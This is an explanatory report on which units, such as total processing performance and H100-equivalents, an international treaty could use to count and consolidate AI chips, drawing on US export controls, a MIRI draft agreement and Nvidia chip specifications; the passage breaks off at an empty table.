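# Units for counting AI chips under a treaty that gathers them into monitored facilities

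## Why an agreement to consolidate AI chips needs a unit

An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor that trains or runs AI models. Developers link thousands of them in data centres to build the most capable systems, so several proposals for international agreements on AI depend on controlling the chips. One form of control is consolidation, in which each state declares its AI chips and gathers them into facilities where inspectors can monitor their use. States that agree to this must also agree which chips count and how much each one counts, so they need a unit. There are four main candidates. Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed at arithmetic by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. H100-equivalents express capacity as a multiple of one Nvidia data-centre chip, the H100. Performance density divides processing performance by chip area, and memory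 bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory.

Earlier arms treaties could use existing units. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers limited warships by tons of displacement, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Chips have no standard unit like these. In a simple tally, a gaming card would count as much as the largest data-centre processor. It is also unclear what counts as one chip, since a single package can hold several pieces of silicon and a circuit board can hold several packages. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explains in its guide to the October 2023 US export rule that exporters must calculate performance at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board. Otherwise a manufacturer could escape the rule by building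 a powerful device from weak parts.

### What consolidation asks of a state

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements and found that only one included chip consolidation. That proposal is an example agreement published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. This report calls it the "MIRI draft". According to MIRI's *Summary*, it would bind the United States and China first and other states later. Its purpose is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

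Article V requires each party to locate its covered chip clusters and consolidate them in declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents, a limit few private individuals would exceed. By the same deadline, the party must submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors have physical access to the facilities. Before moving chips, a party must give 14 days' notice and get approval from the agreement's technical body. Broken chips count as working until that body certifies their destruction.

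Owners keep their chips under these rules. A large data centre can stay where it is under monitoring, while the owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Sets of chips below the limit may remain outside monitored facilities, provided nobody networks them into something larger or rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring. An inspector who finds a dozen unfamiliar processors in a university basement must therefore be able to tell whether they exceed the limit.

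Satellite images will not settle a case like that. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, though they acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking cooling. The MIRI draft's limit is 625 times lower than the size that satellites can reliably find. Between those two sizes, a treaty depends on sales records, registers and visits, so officials need figures they can read off a document and compare.

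Yet the draft has no working definition of an AI chip. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website describes AI chips as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations", includes other hardware that owners could effectively repurpose, and leaves the precise wording to an annex. MIRI's drafters see no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they rely on a cluster's total capacity instead. Any chips that can train or run AI must be monitored once their combined capacity exceeds the limit. The unit used to measure capacity therefore largely determines which chips are monitored.

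The agreement still needs a definition of an AI chip, because Article VI requires monitors to track every new one from the factory to a declared facility and restricts sales to states outside the agreement. A monitor at a factory sees one design at a time and has no cluster whose chips can be added up. The drafters answer that current AI chips stand out by their large, fast memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. That is true now but may not hold for later designs. Scher and Thiergart (2025) faced the same difficulty in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They adopted the US export-control criteria for simplicity, left a full analysis to future work, and warned that people might one day pool gaming processors for a large training run.

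### Three jobs for a unit

Such an agreement may need a unit for three purposes, and a measure that suits one may be useless for another.

The simplest task is deciding whether a single chip falls under the agreement, which must be done when chips leave the factory and when they cross a border. This requires only a fixed threshold, which can be set on almost any measurable property, including a ratio such as performance per square millimetre.

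A national register might mix H100s with older Nvidia parts, Google's TPUs and Huawei's processors, and the parties need one total for all of them. MIRI puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so ten desktop machines might come to one H100-equivalent or to more than three. The draft's examples of clusters that exceed the limit include three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, and a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips. Applying the same limit to both requires a conversion rate between the two designs.

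Then there is the link between hardware and training. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual multiplications and additions that the chips perform, and the MIRI draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. To know how quickly a given stock of chips could break that ban, one multiplies:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

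A thousand H100s working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed perform about 10^18 operations a second. They would pass 10^24 operations in a little under twelve days, while a hundred H100s would need about 117 days. A limit on unmonitored hardware therefore in effect limits how fast someone could cheat, and only a unit that includes a rate of work can be used to calculate that speed directly.

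Four of the eight existing proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined set numerical thresholds. The threshold at which a cluster needs monitoring or a licence is 16 H100s in the MIRI draft, 10^17 operations per second in a proposal by Miotti and colleagues, and 10^18 in one by Aguirre. The last two equal about 100 and 1,000 H100s at the chip's speed on 16-bit numbers, but about half as many at its speed on 8-bit numbers. Unless the agreement specifies a number format, two governments can sign the same figure and interpret it as different amounts of hardware.

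### What there is to measure on a chip

Training or running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip does this with many small arithmetic units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. By convention, the multiplication and addition count as two operations. The chip's peak speed is the number of units multiplied by the operations each performs per clock cycle and the number of cycles per second. The H100's peak is about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Real workloads run below the peak because the units spend part of their time waiting for data.

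The number format, or bit length, is how many binary digits (bits) a chip uses to store each number. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits, while AI developers have found that 16, 8 or even 4 can be enough. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less bandwidth to move, so halving the bit length typically lets a chip perform about twice as many operations per second. A figure for a chip's speed is therefore incomplete unless it includes the number format.

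Most data-centre AI chips hold data for the processor in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory silicon in the same package as the processor. The memory's capacity (80 gigabytes on the H100, the MIRI draft's reference chip) and its bandwidth can vary independently of each other and of arithmetic speed, so a designer can pair slow arithmetic with plenty of memory. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced that the draft now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of such memory, even if its processing performance is below the limit.

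Large models do not fit on one chip, and large training runs need thousands of chips, so chips also have links for exchanging intermediate results. The speed of these links, called interconnect bandwidth, strongly affects whether many chips can work together as one machine, though it has little effect on what a chip can do alone.

The last property to consider is the area of a chip's silicon. Factories cut wafers into rectangular pieces, called dies, and a bigger die has room for more arithmetic units. A more advanced manufacturing process also fits more of them into the same area, which is why CSET describes performance per unit of area as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. This figure depends on which silicon is included. US officials count processor dies, including their built-in caches, if they are made with a sufficiently modern type of transistor, and leave out the separate memory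 stacks. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) defines a parallel measure for memory as memory bandwidth divided by the area of the memory package or stack.

### Why the evidence comes from export controls

No treaty on AI chips exists, so the best evidence on how these units work in practice comes from the United States, which has put numerical limits on exports of AI chips since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the controls, and entry 3A090 in its control list defines the restricted AI chips. The main steps came in October 2022, October 2023, April 2025 and January 2026. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) covers the January step, which eased licensing for some chips bound for China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues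 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) covers a further rule of November 2026, under which 3A090 remains in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Belfield, who sees in the early rules "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the most advanced chips. The controls are useful evidence because companies with a great deal of money at stake studied each limit and designed products to fit beneath it, legally and in public. The parallel with a treaty is imperfect, since export rules apply to items for sale, while a consolidation rule would apply to everything a state holds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also points out that the export controls depend on some way to stop buyers from pooling weaker chips but do not provide one.

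### Five tests of a unit

A unit should reflect how useful a chip is for AI, so a chip that scores twice as high as another should be able to do about twice as much training or twice as much inference (running a finished model). MIRI's drafters chose H100-equivalents because they regard arithmetic speed as a chip's most relevant property and think memory matters less. That judgement may be right for training but wrong for inference, because the two make different demands on the hardware.

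It should also be possible to add the unit up across chips. Operations per second and gigabytes of memory can be added this way, but ratios such as performance density cannot, because two chips that each have a performance density of 5 still have a performance density of 5 together.

Declared figures may also be hard to check. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that an inspector might want to estimate a chip's peak performance independently, because the company that sold it could be colluding with the state under inspection, especially if the company is from that state. Even friendly parties can lack the means to check. According to CSET, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs have no technology for screening incoming design files against the US limits, and rely mainly on their customers to supply accurate figures.

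The export controls are most instructive about how well a unit resists redesign. A poor unit lets a designer greatly lower a chip's score with little loss of usefulness. BIS came to believe that chips made to fit under its first limits could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it changed the criteria within about a year. Under a treaty, a state that designs its own chips could also tailor them to score low, and it could do so more patiently and less publicly than a company.

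Finally, the unit has to keep its meaning as chips change. The spread of shorter number formats has already changed what "operations per second" implies, and any unit based on a particular product will outlive that product. Progress in software is a separate problem. MIRI's drafters use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that pace, a limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall by a factor of nine in two years to give the same protection, even if the unit's meaning stayed the same.

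## Total processing performance: operations per second multiplied by bit length

Total processing performance (TPP) is the main measure of an AI chip in the US export controls, and MIRI's drafters borrowed it to define their own unit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) published the formula in its October 2023 rule, in the technical notes to entry 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

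MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations the chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition to a running total. Datasheets usually give the doubled figure already, as TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or TFLOPS (the same for floating-point numbers), so the reader only has to multiply that figure by the bit length.

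### Counting conventions

The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, not that of the running total, which chips often keep in a longer format. Nvidia's Volta chips, for instance, multiplied 16-bit numbers and kept the totals in 32 bits, so their bit length under the formula is 16.

Most AI chips can compute in several number formats, at different speeds. The exporter calculates TPP for each format and uses the highest result. Nvidia's B200 runs 6-bit arithmetic at the same speed as 8-bit arithmetic, so its 6-bit score is a quarter lower and does not affect the chip's TPP.

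Some chips can also skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a regular pattern. Manufacturers like to advertise this "sparse" speed, which is often double the ordinary "dense" speed. TPP uses the dense speed. Nvidia's table for servers with eight B200s lists both speeds for 4-bit numbers but only the sparse speed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A footnote gives the dense speed as half the sparse speed, and a reader who missed it would calculate double the correct TPP.

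The exporter then sums the scores of all the processing units, up to the level of a whole circuit board. For example, Nvidia's Vera Rubin Superchip is a board with two Rubin processors, so its TPP is the sum of their scores.

All these speeds are theoretical maximums. Officials assume that a chip can reach the highest rate its manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so nobody has to run the chip to find its TPP.

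The October 2022 rule had used a looser measure, "bits × TOPS". One company commented that the industry has no consistent definition of an "operation", and another asked whether the rule's mention of bitwise operations covered any kind of data processing. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the measure was ambiguous. It considered publishing a handbook but decided to rewrite the entry instead. CSET regards the old and new measures as extremely similar. The new measure counts only multiply-accumulates, which gives a figure that anyone can look up. But a future chip that ran neural networks with some other kind of arithmetic would score little or nothing.

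### Scores from the H100 to Rubin

The H100's peak speed is 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840, the same figure that If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* gives. Nvidia puts the dense speed of the H100's generation at about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 16,000. The small difference comes mostly from rounding.

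Multiplying by bit length gives the H100 the same TPP in both formats, because halving the length of the numbers doubles the chip's speed. In a similar example from the October 2023 rule, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

Some newer chips do not keep this balance. The table below gives the TPP of four Nvidia designs in each format, calculated from the company's published dense speeds. For example, Nvidia lists 72,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for a server with eight B200s. That is 9,000 trillion per chip, so the TPP of each chip is 9,000 × 4 = 36,000.

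| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit floating-point | 4-bit | TPP under the US rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | about 16,000 | no separate 4-bit speed | about 16,000 |
| B200, eight-chip server | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300, eight-chip server | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 |
| B300, GB300 rack | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

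The B200 scores the same in every format. In its successor, the B300, Nvidia raised the 4-bit speed by 50% and left the other speeds unchanged. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* describes the same pattern in Nvidia's rack-sized systems, where 4-bit arithmetic and memory improved. The B300 has two rows in the table because Nvidia rates it about 10% higher in the liquid-cooled GB300 rack than in the eight-chip server. A treaty register would therefore have to record both the name of a chip's design and which version a state holds.

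Nvidia now sells Rubin, whose scores differ much more between formats. It performs 4,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 17,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so halving the bit length makes it more than four times as fast. Its 8-bit and 4-bit scores are both 2.2 times its 16-bit score. The gap would be much wider without weighting by bit length, since Rubin is nearly nine times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

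Part of the explanation is that the wiring needed to move a number grows in proportion to the number's length, while the area of a simple multiplier grows roughly with the square of the length. Using shorter numbers can therefore free up more chip area than weighting operations by bit length accounts for, and designers can use that area for more arithmetic units.

A chip can also score very differently on two formats of the same bit length. On 8-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent very large and very small values, the B300 scores 36,000. On 8-bit integers it scores only about 1,500, because Nvidia removed most of the chip's speed in that format. The B200 scores 36,000 on both. If a treaty referred to "8-bit operations" without naming the type, the B300 could be given either score, and the two differ by a factor of 24.

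The bit length is open to some argument. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, each block of 16 values shares an 8-bit scaling factor, so each value takes up about 4.5 bits. At that length, Rubin's 4-bit score would be 157,500. The US formula uses the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication, which suggests that 4 is the right number, but it would be better for the treaty text to specify this.

A larger difference depends on what counts as sparse. Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin is 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which would give a TPP of 200,000. Nvidia labels this figure as sparse in its datasheet, so the US rule excludes it, and attributes the speed to hardware that compresses data adaptively. If chips start doing this automatically on ordinary data, treaty parties may disagree about which speed counts as dense.

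### Which score reflects training capacity

A chip's speed in a given format helps with training only if developers can train models in that format. Nvidia's projections offer some evidence about which score to use, although Nvidia sells the chips and the projections describe favourable cases.

Nvidia projects that the B300 will deliver up to 2.6 times the training performance per chip using 8-bit numbers, apparently compared with the H100's generation. The B300's official TPP, which is based on its 4-bit speed, is 3.4 times the H100's. Its 8-bit score is 2.3 times the H100's, which is closer to Nvidia's projection. Faster 4-bit arithmetic does not speed up an 8-bit training run, so the official TPP overstates the B300's training performance.

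For Rubin, the official TPP is a better guide to training performance than the 16-bit score. Nvidia projects that training the language model DeepSeek-R1 would take a quarter as many Rubin chips as B200s. Rubin's official TPP is 3.9 times the B200's, but its 16-bit score is only 1.8 times as high. Nvidia attributes the saving in chips to a fourfold increase in 4-bit training speed, more memory and faster links between chips. Nvidia recommended the 4-bit format for inference when it presented the B300, whereas Rubin's datasheet has a line for 4-bit training.

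A treaty could score every chip on one format, such as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which would make older and newer chips easy to compare. But a state could then build a chip with slow 16-bit arithmetic and fast 8-bit arithmetic, and train on it at a fraction of its proper score. Rubin is already designed partly this way, for commercial reasons. Using each chip's highest score in any format prevents this, since a designer can then lower the score only by slowing down the chip's best format. However, this method overcounts some chips. If a party trained on its B300s in 8-bit numbers, they would count for one and a half times their useful score. Overcounting is probably a better error than undercounting for an agreement meant to stop secret training.

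The number format also changes how much protection a TPP limit gives. Seven B200s have a combined TPP of 252,000, just under the 253,440 at which the MIRI draft would require monitoring. The draft measures a training run in 16-bit equivalents or in total operations, whichever is higher, so each 4-bit operation counts in full towards the ban on runs above 10^24 operations. At half their peak speed, the seven chips would reach that figure in about four years with 16-bit numbers, two years with 8-bit numbers and one year with 4-bit numbers, although their TPP is the same in all three cases.

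### The 4,800 cut-off and the gaming cards under it

Under the October 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, about 30% of an H100's, needs a licence for export to China and some other countries. Data-centre chips below 4,800 may still need one if their performance density is high. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt below 4,800. At or above that threshold they face a lighter procedure, in which the exporter applies to the agency at least 25 days before shipping to China. Gaming cards fall in this group, so they show how a manufacturer responds to a limit on TPP alone.

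Nvidia's RTX 4090 was the top gaming card when the rule came out. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia launches China-specific RTX 4090D Dragon GPU*, its TPP is 5,286, about 10% over the cut-off. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D for the Chinese market. The original card has 16,384 processing cores, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official* gives the new one 14,592, with the same clock speeds and memory. If TPP falls in proportion to the cores, the result is:

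5,286 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 4,708

This is 2% below the cut-off. Raising the clock speed by slightly more than 2% would put the card back above it, but HotHardware reported that Nvidia had also restricted overclocking.

TweakTown's *GALAX GeForce RTX 4090D is 5% slower for gaming* reported benchmarks in which the new card was about 10% slower at AI work, close to the 11% fall in TPP. So TPP measured the change accurately, and the weakness was in the cut-off. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia 24GB RTX 4090D Dragon for China* pointed out that a data centre could presumably make up the difference by buying 12% more cards.

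For the next generation, Nvidia instead reduced only the AI performance. 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reports that the RTX 5090D has virtually the same specifications as the RTX 5090, including clock speeds, so a gamer would notice little difference. Its AI performance is 2,375 "AI TOPS", down from 3,352. Nvidia quotes AI TOPS for this generation as sparse 4-bit operations, so the dense speed is half the advertised figure. On that basis, TPP falls from about 6,700 to 4,750, 1% below the cut-off.

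Nvidia seems to have limited what the hardware does without removing much of it, which raises the question of who could lift the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a manual for an older measure, covers a similar case, in which customers could pay the manufacturer to speed up a computer they already owned. Officials scored such a machine as it was shipped and recalculated the score after any upgrade, assuming that only the manufacturer or its agent could unlock the extra speed. Under a treaty, that restriction would give no protection if the manufacturer belonged to the state under inspection.

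A monitor at the factory would also have trouble. According to CSET, manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, so a bare die can have a higher TPP than the finished product. For example, the RTX 4090D uses a version of the same AD102 design as the RTX 4090.

### Two older measures

Export officials had already changed their minds once about how to count arithmetic on short numbers. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (40 in 2006), coordinates export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. For more than a decade, its members rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. CTP counted arithmetic on short numbers as well as long ones.

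This caused trouble when makers of cheap processors added circuits for multimedia work, which do a lot of short-number arithmetic. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), counting those circuits overstated the scientific capability of ordinary machines by up to a factor of two. Officials were most concerned about vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, but CTP rated collections of cheap processors about as highly. CTP had also become difficult to calculate. The calculation sometimes required confidential details of a computer's design, and experts disagreed about the result even when they had those details.

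According to GAO (2006), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, presidents periodically changed the threshold as technology advanced, and the last increase, in 2002, brought it to 190,000 million operations per second.

In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed to replace CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), and the United States adopted it in April 2006. The formula is a weighted sum over a computer's processors:

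APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak speed on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero. In the manual's examples, drawn from machines of the time, a core of an AMD Opteron, a common server processor, performed 0.0052 trillion operations per second and scored 0.00156. A vector processor in the Cray X1E supercomputer performed 0.018 trillion and scored 0.0163. The Cray processor was about three and a half times as fast but scored about ten times as high.

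APP suited the scientific simulations that officials had in mind, but it would be useless for measuring AI chips. Nvidia gives the H100 about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second and the B200 about 37 trillion. The B300 has only 1.25 trillion, because Nvidia removed most of the chip's capacity for 64-bit arithmetic. With equal weights, the B300 would have about one fiftieth of the H100's APP, although it is much better for AI. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security still applied APP to whole computers and used TPP for individual chips.

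Officials stopped counting operations on short numbers in 2006 because these operations inflated the scores of machines they did not want to control. AI made those operations important again, and TPP includes them. A treaty meant to last for decades should allow for another change of this kind.

### Peak speed and useful work

TPP is an upper limit on what a chip can do. The 2006 manual describes APP the same way, as a "not to exceed" value that leaves out memory and input/output. But APP makes a rough correction for real use. Officials gave vector machines a weight of 0.9, based on the share of peak speed they reached on the applications of interest, and chose 0.3 for other machines to reflect their poorer relative performance. TPP has no such correction, so two chips with the same peak count equally even if one spends far more time waiting for data.

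Nvidia's projections for Rubin suggest the size of this effect. Rubin's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is almost nine times that of the H100's generation. Nvidia compared systems with four chips of each kind and projected that Rubin would train two large language models, GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, at no more than six times the speed in 8-bit arithmetic, even though it assumed four times as much network speed per chip for Rubin. In these projections, about a third of the increase in peak speed does not turn into faster training.

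TPP does not count some of the work a model does. A language model's attention layers, which work out how the words in a text relate to one another, need exponentials as well as multiplications. Nvidia doubled the B300's speed at exponentials, from 5 trillion to 10.7 trillion a second, and reports up to twice the speed in the attention layers, but the change adds nothing to the chip's TPP. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* reports that Rubin doubles the rate again for 16-bit numbers, because exponentials can hold up the rest of the calculation. The article also describes changes that let one piece of work start before another has finished, which keep the arithmetic units busier without raising their peak speed.

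Measuring speed on real programs would capture these effects, but the result would depend on the program. According to the 2006 manual, officials wanted a rating that was easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit, and that gave a single number for each computer. The manual also notes that better compilers and tuning can sometimes double an application's performance, so a state's declared total could rise without any new hardware. Before adopting APP, US officials also considered formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth, and simply counting processors. They found that all the alternatives raised problems of definition or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did.

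The case for leaving memory out is weaker for AI chips, because slow memory is one of the main reasons their arithmetic units stand idle. Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, has a low TPP but fast memory, which makes it much more useful for running models than its TPP suggests.

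## H100-equivalents: counting against a reference chip

The MIRI draft expresses its limit on undeclared clusters in H100-equivalents. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains the draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues base the unit on the H100 SXM, the version of the chip for large servers. They give its capacity as 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or a TPP of 15,840. To convert any other chip, one divides:

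H100-equivalents = TPP ÷ 15,840

The H100-equivalent is therefore TPP under a more familiar name. It follows the same rules on number formats and sparse speeds, so if TPP overstates a chip's performance, the chip's count in H100-equivalents does too.

Scher and colleagues put arithmetic speed ahead of memory. They chose the H100 as the reference chip because others were already using it as one, including Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents in its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, because it considers a reference chip much more intuitive than operations per second. An official can picture 16 H100s as two ordinary servers, but most people can't picture the same quantity written as 253,440 TPP.

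The unit also avoids some problems with counting chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell processors by October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats this as 3 million, because Huang was counting dies and each Blackwell package holds two. The total in H100-equivalents is the same whether dies or packages are counted. Chip counts also don't reflect improvements in design. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster. The shipment of roughly 800,000 chips came to 2 million H100-equivalents.

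### Several units with one name

The MIRI draft defines an H100-equivalent using two figures for the H100, its 16-bit speed and its TPP, which can give different counts for other chips. Nvidia's Rubin counts as 4.0 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed and 8.8 by TPP. The draft says elsewhere that a cluster's capacity is the sum of its chips' TPP, so TPP is presumably the intended measure, but the definition of the unit should specify it.

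Readers could also confuse the draft's two uses of the number 15,840. It is the TPP of one H100 (990 trillion operations per second multiplied by 16 bits) and the combined 16-bit speed of sixteen H100s, in trillions of operations per second. Anyone who mixed up the two would be wrong by a factor of 16.

Epoch AI uses the same name for a different quantity. It divides a chip's peak speed on dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, because its researchers understand that 8-bit formats are now common in inference and training at the major developers. For chips without 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* compares 16-bit speeds instead.

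According to Epoch AI, using TPP or another bit length can change the ratios between chips but usually doesn't, because a chip's speed tends to rise in proportion as the numbers get shorter. The B200, for example, counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents under both the MIRI draft and Epoch AI's method. The B300 is an exception because of its faster 4-bit arithmetic. In the eight-chip server, it counts as 3.4 H100-equivalents under the MIRI draft and 2.3 under Epoch AI's method. In the GB300 rack, where Nvidia rates the chip slightly higher, the figures are 3.8 and 2.5.

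The exception matters because there are so many B300s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the B300 was bringing in most of Nvidia's AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had shipped about 940,000 B300s by October 2025, and it uses the rack version's specifications for them. These chips amount to about 2.4 million H100-equivalents under Epoch AI's definition and about 3.6 million under the MIRI draft's. The difference of 1.2 million is about 8% of the world total of 15 million that Epoch AI announced in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

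The ranking of chips can even change with longer numbers. Epoch AI lists AMD's MI325X as 2.4 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 on 32-bit numbers, and the newer B300 as only 1.2 times as fast as the H200. Nobody proposes 32-bit speed as the unit, because developers rarely need 32-bit arithmetic for most of a training run, but the example shows that an "equivalent" is poorly defined unless the number format is specified.

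Epoch AI's definition suits its purpose of tracking the growth of computing power in an open market, where companies do not design chips to score low in its database. Under a treaty, the definition would have the weakness of any single-format score, which the MIRI draft's definition avoids by using TPP. Published estimates of national stocks may still use Epoch AI's unit, which matters to treaty negotiators who rely on them.

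### Converting real chips

The table below converts eight chips to H100-equivalents. The TPP figures for Nvidia's chips come from the company's published speeds, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the same 4-bit speed of 9,000 trillion dense operations a second for the B200. The figure for Google's TPU v7 comes from Epoch AI's estimate that it performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. The last column gives the largest number of each chip that stays within 16 H100-equivalents under the MIRI draft's definition.

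| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents, MIRI draft | H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's method | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16 |
| B200, eight-chip server | 36,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 7 |
| B300, eight-chip server | 54,000 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 1 |
| TPU v7 | about 36,000 | about 2.3 | about 2.3 | 6 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming card) | about 6,700 | 0.42 | not counted | 37 |
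| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 5,286 | 0.33 | not counted | 47 |

Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its sales data, although it notes that some people use them for AI. The MIRI draft makes no such exception, so a room with 38 RTX 5090s would need monitoring.

The H200 counts the same as the H100 because the unit does not measure memory, which is where the H200 is better. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, both chips contain the same processor die, but the H100 has five stacks of memory and the H200 has six stacks of a more advanced kind. SemiAnalysis lists 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100, against 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200. Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory would add about $4,000 to the price at Nvidia's usual profit margin. A state could replace sixteen H100s with sixteen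 H200s without changing its declared capacity. This swap would break MIRI's later limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory per cluster, which allows only nine H200s.

The draft's examples of clusters above the limit imply values for other chips. Each of the 32 TPU v6e chips in one example must count for more than half an H100. Another is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 B200s that comes to about 180 H100-equivalents, or eleven times the limit.

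### Where the limit of 16 falls

A covered chip cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents, so a set of exactly 16 H100s, which is two standard eight-chip servers with a combined TPP of 253,440, may stay outside a declared facility. A single eight-chip B200 server counts as 18.2 H100-equivalents and must be in a declared facility. The same rule applies to a single Nvidia Vera Rubin Superchip, a circuit board that carries two Rubin chips and counts as 17.7.

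As chips get larger, fewer combinations come close to the limit. An owner of Rubins can keep one outside monitoring but not two, which leaves almost half the allowance unused. Once a single chip exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, the rule will in effect require every such chip to be monitored, even if it isn't connected to another.

Rounding can also determine whether a set of chips exceeds the limit. Using Nvidia's rounded 8-bit speed gives sixteen H100s a TPP of 256,000, about 1% over the limit. The draft avoids this problem for the H100 by giving it a fixed value, but it could arise with any other design whose maker publishes rounded speeds. The simplest remedy would be an annex listing the agreed count for each design, so inspectors would only have to identify the chip.

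The unit has a smaller role in tracking sales. Private owners could assemble an unmonitored cluster from loose chips, so the draft asks parties to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. This covers the sale of a single B200 but not a single RTX 5090. Scher and colleagues considered requiring owners to register all chips above that size, but decided against it because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once parties have declared their clusters.

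### From hardware to training time

Scher and colleagues estimate how long large training runs would take on unmonitored hardware. They assume a set of 16 H100s that trains on 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. To repeat the calculation from TPP, one first divides TPP by the bit length to get operations per second in trillions. The time needed is then:

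seconds = operations × bit length ÷ (TPP × 10^12 × share of the peak achieved)

A run of 10^22 operations takes 10^22 × 8 ÷ (253,440 × 10^12 × 0.5), or about 631,000 seconds (7.3 days). A run of 10^24 operations takes a hundred times as long, or two years. Both results match the draft.

The formula contains the bit length, so the same TPP gives different times in other formats:

| Size of training run | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
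|---|---|---|---|
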